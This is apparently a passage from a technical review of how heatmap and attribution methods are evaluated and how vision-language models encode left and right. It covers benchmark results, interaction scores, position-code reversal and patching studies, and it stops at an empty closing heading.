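*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests whether heatmaps highlight the right objects in 10,000 newly generated CLEVR pictures of 3 to 10 objects each. Every CLEVR question comes with a program, a list of steps that produces the answer from a description of the scene. For "What colour is the sphere to the left of the cube?", the program finds the cube, collects everything to its left, picks out the sphere and looks up its colour. Arras and colleagues used the objects these steps return to make masks of the pixels a heatmap should highlight.

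The 39,761 simple questions each concern a single object, and the mask covers only that object. The 100,000 complex questions include relations, comparisons and counting. Which objects matter for these can be defined in more than one way, so each question has several masks. The strictest mask covers the objects that the program must identify individually, such as the cube and the sphere in the example. A wider mask adds every group of objects that the program handles in intermediate steps, such as everything to the left of the cube.

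Arras and colleagues trained their own relation network, which answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. They then measured the accuracy of its heatmaps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{sum of the scores inside the mask}}{\text{sum of all scores}}$$

Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. The table shows averages for seven of the methods, using the strictest mask for the complex questions.

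| Method | Simple: mass | Simple: rank | Complex: mass | Complex: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

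(Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive values backwards, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.)

On simple questions, the best results came from LRP, which placed 85% of its score on the one relevant object and 96% on objects of any kind. Which object is relevant depends on the question as well as the picture, so the heatmaps must reflect both. LRP did almost as well on complex questions, so its heatmaps are a good guide to which objects the network used.

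Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, did worst. It weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the channel's average gradient, which discards information about where the gradient was high. Earlier tests, in which researchers randomised a network's weights, had favoured Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation, so the ranking of methods depends on the test.

The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that worked best on the simple questions. Integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black image. The best version of LRP follows only positive contributions, and the basic LRP rule performed very poorly when used in every layer. The results for complex questions exclude counting questions, which make up about a third of the complex questions,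 and questions about whether something exists when the answer is no.

### Different relations with the same mask

The masks can't show which relation the network used. "Is the cube the same material as the cylinder?" and "Is the cube the same size as the cylinder?" have the same strict mask, because both programs identify the same two objects. Spatial relations can also share a mask. Suppose the question asks for the colour of the sphere to the left of the cube, and that sphere is also behind the cube. A network that confuses "left of" with "behind" will still name the right colour, and a map that covers the cube and the sphere will get full marks. The same map will also get full marks if the network looks for any sphere in the left half of the picture.

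A map has a mass accuracy of 1 even if its entire score falls on the sphere and none on the cube. Its rank accuracy would be lower, since the sphere fills only part of the mask, but rank accuracy is also lower for a map that correctly highlights only the edges of both objects.

### XAI-TRIS and background pixels

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, compared 16 attribution methods with simple image filters that ignore the model. Their pictures are 64 pixels wide and show T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris pieces on a noisy background. Each dataset has 40,000 pictures. Two of the tasks are relevant here:

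- In the moved-and-rotated task, one piece appears anywhere in the picture, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network must identify it.
- In the XOR task, both pieces appear in fixed places, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. The network must decide whether the two match.

The convolutional networks were at least 99.9% accurate on both tasks. Fully connected networks scored between 88.9% and 99.5% on the moved-and-rotated task, depending on the background, and at least 99.9% on XOR. But when the background was smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which only marks sharp changes in brightness, located the pieces better than nearly all the attribution methods on both tasks. Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the moved-and-rotated task, because they had to make the pieces stand out strongly for the networks to learn it.

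The XOR task also shows that a perfect heatmap may reveal little. The pieces never move, so the correct map is the same for every picture, whether or not the pieces match. Clark and colleagues compare the absolute values of the scores, so a map could get full marks without showing the answer or the rule behind it.

The methods highlight the background partly because of suppressor variables, which carry no information about the answer by themselves but help the model remove noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a simple example. One pixel contains signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$, and another contains only the noise, $x_2 = d$. The model outputs $x_1 - x_2$, which is exactly $s$. Both pixels have equally large weights, although $x_2$ contains no signal.

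Clark and colleagues count any credit for $x_2$ as a false positive. That standard makes sense for a doctor who wants to know where a disease is visible in a scan, but it is wrong for someone auditing the model, because changing $x_2$ changes the output. The formula has the same form as the ball's height minus the paddle's, so leaving out $x_2$ would omit one of the two quantities being compared.

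PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, removes this credit. It starts with the weights $w$ from a local linear explanation such as LIME, and calculates the linear model's output, $\tilde y = w \cdot x$, on nearby training examples. Without a regularisation term, each feature's new score is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

In the example, $\tilde y$ equals $s$, which is independent of the noise, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. This works only if the neighbourhood is wide enough. In a very small one, the data vary about equally in every direction, so the formula only rescales LIME's weights. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a similar result for a three-variable XOR problem, but state it for neighbourhoods of any size.

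PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moved-and-rotated tasks. But when the moved pieces were on smoothed noise, it was no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, about 97% of its score fell outside the lesions, compared with 89% for integrated gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the strongest scores, PatternLocal's were the closest to the lesions on average. Even then, 83% of its score fell outside them, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, though the integrated gradients figure varied enormously between scans. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong.

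### A score for two features together

If an answer depends on two objects together, it seems natural to score the pair by how much its joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all subsets $S$ of the other features:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

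According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), Grabisch and Roubens proved that this is the only index that satisfies four conditions modelled on those for Shapley values and gives single features their ordinary Shapley values. Its scores don't generally add up to the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) changes the weights so that they do.

Interaction scores provide information that single scores lack. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either A or B is present, and another adds ½ for each. With both objects present, A and B get a Shapley value of ½ in both models, just as they do in the models that need both objects. The interaction scores are different:

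| Model | A | B | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both objects | ½ | ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Either object is enough | ½ | ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Each object adds ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 |

On the four-cell row, masking has the same effect on the presence, order and place models, so all three fall in the top line of this table, with an interaction of 1. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 1 to the pair and 0 to each object in all three models, and any other choice of weights would also give the three models identical scores. The score of 1 shows that A and B matter jointly, but not whether the model checks their order, their places or just their presence.

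### Taylor-CAM

Taylor-CAM measures interactions with derivatives instead of masking. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, explain the idea with a driving example. A yield sign means "stop" if a car is passing and "go" if the road is empty, so changing the car changes the importance of the sign. For two regions $i$ and $j$ of a convolutional network's feature map, a simple version of the score is

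$$S_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{p,m} x_{ip}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_{ip}\,\partial x_{jm}}\Big)^2$$

where $x_{ip}$ is the $p$-th number that describes region $i$, and $F$ is the output. The second derivative shows how the effect of one region changes when the other region changes slightly.

On the smooth versions of the four-cell models, these derivatives contain more information than the interaction index. B is in cell 3, and we can take the second derivative with respect to B's strength there and A's strength in each of the other cells:

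| Model | A in cell 1 | A in cell 2 | A in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Place | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The derivative for the actual pair, with A in cell 1, is the same in all three models. As with the plain gradient, the models' derivatives differ only at the empty cells. Taylor-CAM can keep these differences because it multiplies by the value of only one of the two regions, but a reader who looks only at the strongest pair will miss them.

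In many trained networks, the derivatives are less informative. A network made of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Lerman and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth function for regression, but for classifiers they rely on the softmax at the end. With two classes, if $z$ is the difference between the class scores and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

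$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x\,\partial y} = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}$$

wherever $z$ is locally linear. This is just the product of two single gradients and a factor that is the same for every pair. It can be large even if $x$ and $y$ contribute to $z$ independently.

### Guessing the question from the highlighted pairs

Lerman and colleagues tested Taylor-CAM on a relation network trained on Sort-of-CLEVR. They used three questions: which shape is closest to a given object, which is furthest from it, and how many objects have the same shape. For each question, they took 20 pictures on which the network answered correctly and checked whether the highest-scoring pair matched the given object and an object relevant to the answer. They compared Taylor-CAM with GLIDER, another method based on second derivatives, and with the two highest-scoring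 regions from Grad-CAM.

In a separate study, ten people saw the four strongest highlights on each picture and guessed which of the three questions the network had been asked. Random guesses would be right about 33% of the time.

| Question | Correct objects: Taylor-CAM | GLIDER | Grad-CAM | Correct guesses: Taylor-CAM | GLIDER | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 90% | 60% | 35% | 76% | 39% | 44% |
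| Furthest | 55% | 35% | 50% | 55% | 39% | 14% |
| Same shape | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48% | 24% | 30% |

Taylor-CAM did best on every question, although it beat Grad-CAM by only one picture out of 20 at finding the objects for "furthest". People also had to guess which object the question was about. With Taylor-CAM, they were right between 10% and 47% of the time, depending on the object's colour, compared with 17% for a random choice among six colours.

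People in the human study often inferred the relation from pair scores, but this doesn't contradict the four-cell example, because they also saw the picture. The scores identified the objects, and people worked out the relation from the positions of those objects and the short list of possible questions. For example, if every highlighted pair joins the pink square to something near it, "closest" is a sensible guess. Someone who saw A and B highlighted on the four-cell row might likewise guess "A is left of B", and would be right about only one of the three models.

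The participants were also guessing which question the network had been asked, not how it found the answer. A network asked for the closest shape could find it with a shortcut that works on most pictures. An auditor usually knows the question already and wants to find out whether the network uses such a shortcut.

Pair scores can still suggest what to look for. In another test by Lerman and colleagues, a network had to answer "stop" if a picture contained both a car and a yield sign (a red triangle). Sometimes the strongest pair was a car and the sign, as expected. In other pictures, Taylor-CAM linked one car to all the other cars. Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network was checking that none of the cars was red. No two objects had the same colour, so the absence of a red car implied that the sign was there. This is plausible, and pictures with several cars and no red object would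 test it, because a network that used this shortcut would answer "stop" even without a sign.

### Pair scores since 2025

Recent work has extended interaction scores to much larger models, but much of it still relies on hiding parts of the input. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It divides a task into phases and calculates the same four-term difference for a block of input from an earlier phase and one from a later phase. A positive score suggests the blocks complement each other, and a negative score suggests they are redundant or one suppresses the other, but neither shows whether the order of events mattered.

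*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) calculates contributions for pairs of tokens from a transformer's attention weights, then uses Shapley values to combine them into one score per token. The final map no longer shows which tokens contributed together. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) keeps the interactions when explaining networks that measure how well a picture matches a caption. It uses a relative of the Shapley index that weights subsets of the inputs differently.

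*MultiSHAP* (2025) scores the interaction between each image patch and each word. It needs only the model's outputs on masked inputs, so it works with any model that accepts them. For the breakfast table, it could show that the word "cup" interacts with the patch that contains the cup, and "plate" with the patch that contains the plate. But "left of" involves both patches and the words of the question, and MultiSHAP has no score for the two patches together. Even if it had one, the score would come from hiding the cup and the plate, so it wouldn't show how the model responds when they swap places.

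## Left and right in vision-language models

If a model says that the cup is to the left of the plate, we might hope that its heatmap at least leans the right way, with most of the score to the left of the plate. Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, turned this idea into a measurement. The model has to say whether a target object is to the left of, to the right of, above or below a reference object, and the method needs a box around each. On the breakfast table, the cup is the target and the plate is the reference. CREG (Compass Relational Evidence Graph) then turns the heatmap into a compass reading:

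1. It finds the direction and distance of every image token from the centre of the plate.
2. It divides the directions into eight sectors of 45 degrees and adds up the scores in each, giving less weight to distant tokens.
3. It takes the middle of the highest-scoring sector as the heatmap's direction, and measures the angle between this and the true direction from the plate to the cup.

An error of 180 degrees means the heatmap points the opposite way, and random scores should give an error of about 90 degrees on average. Even a map with a single bright spot on the cup can't have an average error of 0, because the compass has only eight directions. If the true direction is equally likely to be anywhere in a sector, the middle of the sector is off by about 11 degrees on average. Tan and colleagues measured 11.5 degrees for artificial maps of this kind.

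### Compass errors of real heatmaps

The table shows average errors in degrees for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on three sets of photographs.

| Heatmap | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 61.1 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| RISE | 62.0 | 56.9 | 47.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Attention rollout | 74.8 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 75.3 | 79.1 | 90.7 |
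| Target's box only | 32.7 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Random scores | 89.9 | 94.2 | 91.4 |

(Transformer Attribution combines attention weights with gradients, attention rollout multiplies attention weights through the layers, and RISE masks random parts of the image.)

The best attribution method on each dataset had an error of 47 to 61 degrees. Integrated gradients performed at chance on VG-Spatial, although Tan and colleagues ran them on only 60 examples per dataset. The box control gives every token inside the target's box the same score and every other token zero, without using the model. It beat the best attribution method by 28 to 34 degrees.

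Tan and colleagues warn that the box control is a biased baseline. It puts its whole score on the target, and the error is the angle to the target, so its error is low by construction. They conclude only that the attribution maps are more diffuse than the box, less directional, or both. They also stress that CREG measures what attribution methods show, not how the model represents space internally.

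The control also shows that a small error isn't evidence of a relational cause. On the four-cell row, the heatmaps of the presence, order and place models all give A and B equal scores. From A, all three compasses point at B, even the presence model's, whose output doesn't depend on where the objects are.

### Does the compass follow the question?

Tan and colleagues ran three diagnostics of what the compass readings depend on. In one, they kept the photograph fixed and explained a different answer, such as "right" instead of "left". The reading matched the relation they explained 24.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. A reading that stayed the same for every answer would also score 25%, because it would match one of the four relations.

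This may not be a fault in the heatmaps. If the cup is on the left, its position is evidence both for "left" and against "right", so a good heatmap for either answer should highlight it. Tan and colleagues add that the gradients of the different answers may be too similar for a sensitive test. When they swapped the two objects' roles in the question, the direction of the peak changed by 98.5 degrees on average, with a wide spread. It would change by 180 degrees if it followed the roles, while two unrelated directions would differ by 90 degrees on average. The heatmap is therefore sensitive to the question, but there is little sign that it follows the relation between the objects.

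Another diagnostic moved the centre of the compass. If the scores are arranged around the reference object, the error should be lowest when the compass is centred there. On COCO-Pairs, the error was 58.1 degrees with the compass at the true centre, 54.0 at random points and 49.0 at points in the background. A map that concentrates on the target could also produce this result, because it points towards the target from any centre. The remaining diagnostic moved the reference object while keeping the target in place. Changes in direction explained 1.3% of the variation in the compass readings and changes in location explained 6.9%. Most of the variation came from differences between images.

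The compass seems to work. Tan and colleagues tested it on artificial maps that mixed a spot on the target with a wedge pointing 90 degrees away from it. The compass followed the wedge in 63% of cases when the wedge made up 30% of the mixture, and in 88% when it made up half. So if the real heatmaps had contained a strong directional pattern, CREG would probably have detected it.

Compass readings did not improve as answers became more accurate. Three kinds of brief extra training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on VSR from 55% to between 71% and 75%, but the compass error rose from 61.1 degrees to between 61.7 and 70.0. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B was 72% accurate and had an error of 69.5 degrees, even with the attribution method that worked best for it.

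A right answer and a wrong answer can also have almost the same map. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examines questions that a model answers correctly when there are two options but incorrectly when a third, spatial option is added. In two selected examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention heatmaps with and without the third option are nearly identical and cover the same two objects.

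### Reversing the position code

To find out what the answer depends on, we have to change something and see whether the answer changes. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns patches of the photograph into image tokens, and a language model processes those tokens together with the words of the question. Information about left and right could reach the answer in three ways: through the pixels within each patch, through the vision encoder's position code, or through the order and position codes of the image tokens in the language model. Flipping the photograph changes all three at once.

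Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed them separately. In their main experiment, the pixels stay where they are and only the vision encoder's horizontal code is reversed. If the image is $W$ patches wide, a patch in column $w$ gets the code of column

$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

With four columns, numbered 0 to 3, a cup in column 0 gets the code for column 3. If the model relies on this code, it should answer as if someone had flipped the photograph left to right.

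The table shows the results for the three headline models on CV-Bench, which has 383 questions about left and right. The last three rows cover only questions that the model answers correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph.

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer matches flipped-image answer | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Answer with reversed code matches flipped-image answer | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
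| Reversed code changes a left–right answer | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Reversed code changes an up–down answer | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Reversed codes in the language model change a left–right answer | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, matched the flipped-image answer on 87.5% of questions after the reversal. But it had matched on 46.0% before the reversal, mostly because it answers "left" so often, and part of the effect comes from the model defaulting to "left".

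Cui, Yang and colleagues point out that the architecture makes an effect of this kind likely. Apart from the position code, a vision transformer treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever it is, so changing the code is close to moving the patch. The experiment measures how much this changes the final answer. The reverse test gave a consistent result. When they flipped the pixels but restored the original position codes, the answer moved away from the flipped-image answer on 76% to 91% of questions in the three models.

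The code matters mostly in four of the 32 blocks in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder. These four let every patch attend to every other, while the rest limit attention to small windows. Reversing the code in the four blocks changed as many answers as reversing it everywhere (95.4%), and reversing it in the last block alone changed 72.5%. Reversing it in all 28 windowed blocks changed only 6.7%.

Up–down answers follow the position code less consistently. Reversing the vertical code changed 51% to 70% of them in the three models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also tends to treat things higher in the photograph as farther away, and reversing the vertical code changed 43.9% of its answers about which object is closer. Random vertical rearrangements changed fewer of these answers but pushed them in the same direction. The model's use of height therefore depends on an intact code, but the effect isn't specific to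 reversal.

### Other ways to rearrange the code

With only two possible answers, any disruption that changes an answer produces the opposite one, so disruption could account for some of the 84% to 93%. A second benchmark, What'sUp, offers four options for its photographs (left, right, on and under), so an answer can also change to an irrelevant option. Reversing the code changed at least 99% of the left–right answers there. The share that switched to the opposite side was 72% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 95% in InternVL3-2B, and most of the remaining answers became "on" or "under".

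When random permutations of the columns changed a Qwen model's answer, the answer was much less likely to move to the opposite side. In Qwen3-VL-4B, only 3% to 12% of the changed answers did so, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options.

On CV-Bench, Cui, Yang and colleagues located both objects in more than half of the photographs and sorted the random permutations by whether they reversed the objects' order:

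| Answers that change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permutation keeps the order | 31% | 17% | 44% |
| Random permutation reverses the order | 62% | 45% | 70% |
| Full reversal of the code | 96% | 94% | 87% |

The objects' order clearly matters, but so does disruption from the permutation itself, since many answers change even when the order stays the same. The comparison also doesn't show whether the effect of order comes from the objects' positions relative to each other or from the target's position in the photograph, because a permutation that reverses the order will often move the target into the other half as well. Cui, Yang and colleagues say they did not separate these two explanations.

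Another control, the half-grid shift, swaps the codes of the left and right halves but keeps the order within each half. It changed 78% to 84% of the answers, almost as many as the full reversal in some models. Every object changes halves under this shift, but two objects that start in the same half keep their order. If the answer depended only on which half the target is in, it would change as often for these pairs as for pairs that start in different halves.

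In the two Qwen models, the shift changed answers 46 and 50 percentage points more often when it reversed the objects' order than when it preserved it, which suggests that the answers depend on the objects' positions relative to each other. In InternVL3-2B, the shift changed 82.6% of answers when it reversed the order and 96.8% when it preserved it. Random guessing after disruption would change only about half, so InternVL3-2B looks more like the breakfast-table model that checks which half of the photograph the cup is in. This interpretation goes further than the paper's own. The comparison was also made after the fact, and pairs in the same half may differ in other ways from pairs that straddle the middle. Still, it suggests that models can reach similar answers by different rules.

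Reversing the position codes in the language model changed almost nothing. For Qwen2.5-VL this is weak evidence, because its horizontal codes are so faint that the reversal rotates a query or key by at most 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B the average change in angle was 0.32 radians, but only 2.5% of answers changed. Reordering the image tokens fed to the language model also had little effect on left–right answers.

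Removing the vision encoder's horizontal code greatly reduced left–right accuracy, to between 48% and 50% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, while up–down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered 44 to 47 questions correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph. Reversing both the token order and the language model's codes then changed about 30% of those answers, so the language model may have its own weak source of left–right information.

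The reversal also lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy at counting objects by 16 to 18 points and left them unable to read single printed words. About a third of their attempts began with the first letters of the word spelled backwards, which suggests that the models read the letters in reverse order but also had trouble recognising them.

### Why a pixel score cannot credit the code

The position-code experiment gives an exact case of a cause that pixel attribution can't credit. Let $f(x, c)$ be the score of "left" minus the score of "right", where $x$ is the photograph and $c$ is the position code. Suppose that reversing the code changes $f$ from +2 to −2. If we ask integrated gradients to explain the change, with the first run as the baseline and the second as the input, every pixel has the same value in both:

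$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = 0$$

The scores add up to 0, but the output changed by −4. Masking and Shapley values fail too, because replacing a pixel with its value from the other run changes nothing.

We could instead make a separate heatmap for each run. The model needs the cup and the plate both times, so both maps would probably be bright in the same two places. The reader would then see a highlighted cup to the left of a highlighted plate, shown with the answer "right".

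Treating the position code as an input avoids the contradiction. With the original code as the baseline, the position code would get the whole −4. But this only restates the difference between the two outputs, as the swapped baseline did for the four-cell row.

### How a network can compare two places

Position codes give a model the location of each patch, but "left of" requires comparing locations. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, found one way a network can make this comparison. They trained small transformers in the style of CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with captions. Each picture was a row of ten pixels with one or two objects, and the captions were sentences like "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for kinds of object.

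There were 20 kinds of object, and 5 of them never appeared in pairs during training. The networks could still describe new pairs of these objects correctly if training included enough different kinds, and the number of arrangements mattered much less.

Yamamoto and colleagues then studied a simplified image encoder with one layer and four attention heads, in which a special token gathers information from the whole image. In one head, the part of the attention score that depends on position rose steadily from left to right, so the head attended more to whichever object was further right. Other heads attended more to objects on the left.

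This produces a comparison because of how softmax works. Suppose the score rises by $g$ per cell, and the two objects are equally attractive apart from their positions $p_1$ and $p_2$. The ratio of their attention weights is

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = \frac{e^{g p_2}}{e^{g p_1}} = e^{g(p_2 - p_1)}$$

With $g = 0.5$ and objects in cells 3 and 7, the object on the right gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much attention. If both move one cell to the right, the ratio stays the same. Each score depends on an object's absolute position, but softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of attention, so the objects' relative position determines how attention is split between them.

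When Yamamoto and colleagues removed this positional term, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%. The network could still identify the two objects in the picture, but not their order. It had changed from something like the order model in the four-cell row example to something like the presence model.

The same gradient also appeared in pictures of 4 by 4 cells and in a small model that generates text. But the gradient is a proven mechanism only in toy networks, and the most closely analysed encoder lacked some standard parts of a transformer.

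### Order in the background tokens

In larger models, information about an object's place also appears in tokens outside the object. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of three squares, shapes or objects in a line and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green one is. (Enhao Cui and Kelly Cui, who led the two Cui papers, are different people.)

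They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal states. The probes were trained on image tokens covering the objects to predict whether an object was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and they were almost perfect on new pictures. When applied to the background, the same probes gave the same answer throughout each vertical strip. For a row of squares, they also classified the empty tokens above and below the left square as "left".

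A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what effect it has. Suppose the first picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the second has them swapped. They copied the tokens from the right-hand strip of the second picture into the left-hand strip of the first, and those from the left-hand strip into the right. Red stays on the left and blue on the right, but each square's tokens now come from the opposite side of a picture.

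Qwen2-VL-7B's answer changed from red to blue, as if the squares had traded places. Copying only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the answer. The language model's answer therefore depended on the location that the vision encoder had encoded across a whole strip of tokens, even though the tokens' places in the sequence had not changed. This agrees with the position-code experiments, in which the language model's own position codes had little effect.

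It also complicates the compass readings, which Tan and colleagues took from the same model. A heatmap that highlights the empty table above and below the cup may look diffuse but still correctly mark the tokens that carry the cup's location. Nobody has tested whether the diffuse maps highlight these strips. Even a map that did would not show what the location is, only which tokens store it.

### A backup in the language model

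Cui, Prakash and colleagues then removed the vision encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of a single, centred square of the same colour, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from about 100% to between 43% and 62%, depending on the kind of picture, compared with 33% for chance.

The model still did better than chance because the language model could work out some of the order itself. After the removal, copying just the tokens on the squares did change the answer, but only in the middle layers (11 to 20). Pixtral-12B differed from the other four models in that its vision encoder seemed to contribute little, and its language model appeared to construct the order on its own. Pixtral was also only 55% to 63% accurate on these simple pictures, while the others scored at least 96%.

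Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested the probes' directions on ordinary photographs by adding them to every image token. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions. These figures are upper bounds because they use the strength that worked best for each photograph. With one strength chosen in advance, the method corrected 22% to 38% of errors in small held-out sets, compared with 0% to 19% for random directions.

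The accuracies reported for the best-case version, 72% and 82%, match the original accuracy plus the corrected errors, so they seem to leave out any answers that the change turned from right to wrong. It is also unclear why the method works. The paper describes it as amplifying the order information, but the formula makes the same addition to every token, which by itself doesn't widen the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. The result supports the claim that these directions matter to the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model uses them.

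### Places attached to words

Other experiments find an object's location at the word for the object. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, placed objects in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid and recorded the language model's internal state at the object's word in the question. Let $\phi(o; i, j)$ be this state for object $o$ in cell $(i, j)$, and $\bar\phi(o)$ its average over all the cells. Subtracting the average removes what is specific to the object, and averaging over $N$ objects leaves what they share:

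$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big[\phi(o;i,j) - \bar\phi(o)\big]$$

Kang and colleagues call $\Delta(i,j)$ a spatial identifier. The identifiers for the 16 cells form a rough grid of their own, and a simple linear function of the position codes predicts most of their variation. This supports the idea that the identifiers ultimately come from the vision encoder's codes.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the identifiers affect answers by changing them at the word naming the object, without changing the photograph. Across 11 models, this reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of 64.6% of cases. Noise of the same size did so in 29.5%, so a good part of the effect is general disruption. In separate tests, moving an object's identifier also shifted answers about whether the object was near another or between two others.

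When LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B answered incorrectly, their identifiers tended to contradict the true arrangement. In these cases, the later layers may have correctly processed the wrong locations. Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-2B with an extra reward for accurate identifiers. It reached 91% accuracy on photographs, compared with 85% after the same amount of ordinary training.

A spatial identifier gives the location of one object. The word "cup" can carry "upper left" whether or not the image contains a plate, so the relation between cup and plate has to come from comparing the identifiers of the two words. An attribution score on "cup" would combine the word's meaning with this location, just as a score on a patch does.

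### Which object the question is about

"Is the cup to the left of the plate?" and "Is the plate to the left of the cup?" contain the same words but have opposite answers for the same photograph. A model therefore has to identify which object is the target and which is the reference, as well as locate both. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested the two requirements separately by swapping the objects' places and by swapping their roles in the question.

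Some models failed these tests even when their ordinary accuracy was high. On What'sUp, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right for only 81.0% of role swaps and 78.3% of location swaps.

The errors in the position-code study are consistent with this. When Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the roles in questions that the models had got wrong, the models gave the same relation again in 64% to 93% of cases. The models may have mixed up the roles, failed to find the objects, or answered from the target's position in the photograph instead of its position relative to the reference object.

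Song and colleagues used patching to trace how the information moves through the language model. After a location swap, they could restore the original answer by copying the image tokens from the original run in the early layers, the object words in the middle layers, or the last token in the late layers. After a role swap, only the question words and the last token restored the answer, because the image tokens come before the question and so had the same states in both runs.

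They also swapped the location information at the two object words, much as Kang and colleagues had done. At the most effective layer, this reversed the answer in 75.0% of cases for LLaVA-1.6, 93.8% for InternVL3.5 and 87.5% for Pixtral. The swap also worked, though less well, when a written description replaced the picture, so the mechanism isn't purely visual.

Song and colleagues found a separate direction for the roles by comparing a word's internal state when its object was the target with its state when the same object was the reference. They averaged over two phrasings, one with the target first and one with it second, so that the difference wouldn't just reflect word order. Weakening this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than weakening random directions of the same size did.

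Strengthening the direction helped, but only a little on photographs. On What'sUp's left, right, above and below questions, the share of role swaps for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.6, from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral and from 96.1% to 96.6% for InternVL3.5. The direction therefore carries over to photographs, although Song and colleagues estimated it from artificial scenes.

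### How far the accounts agree

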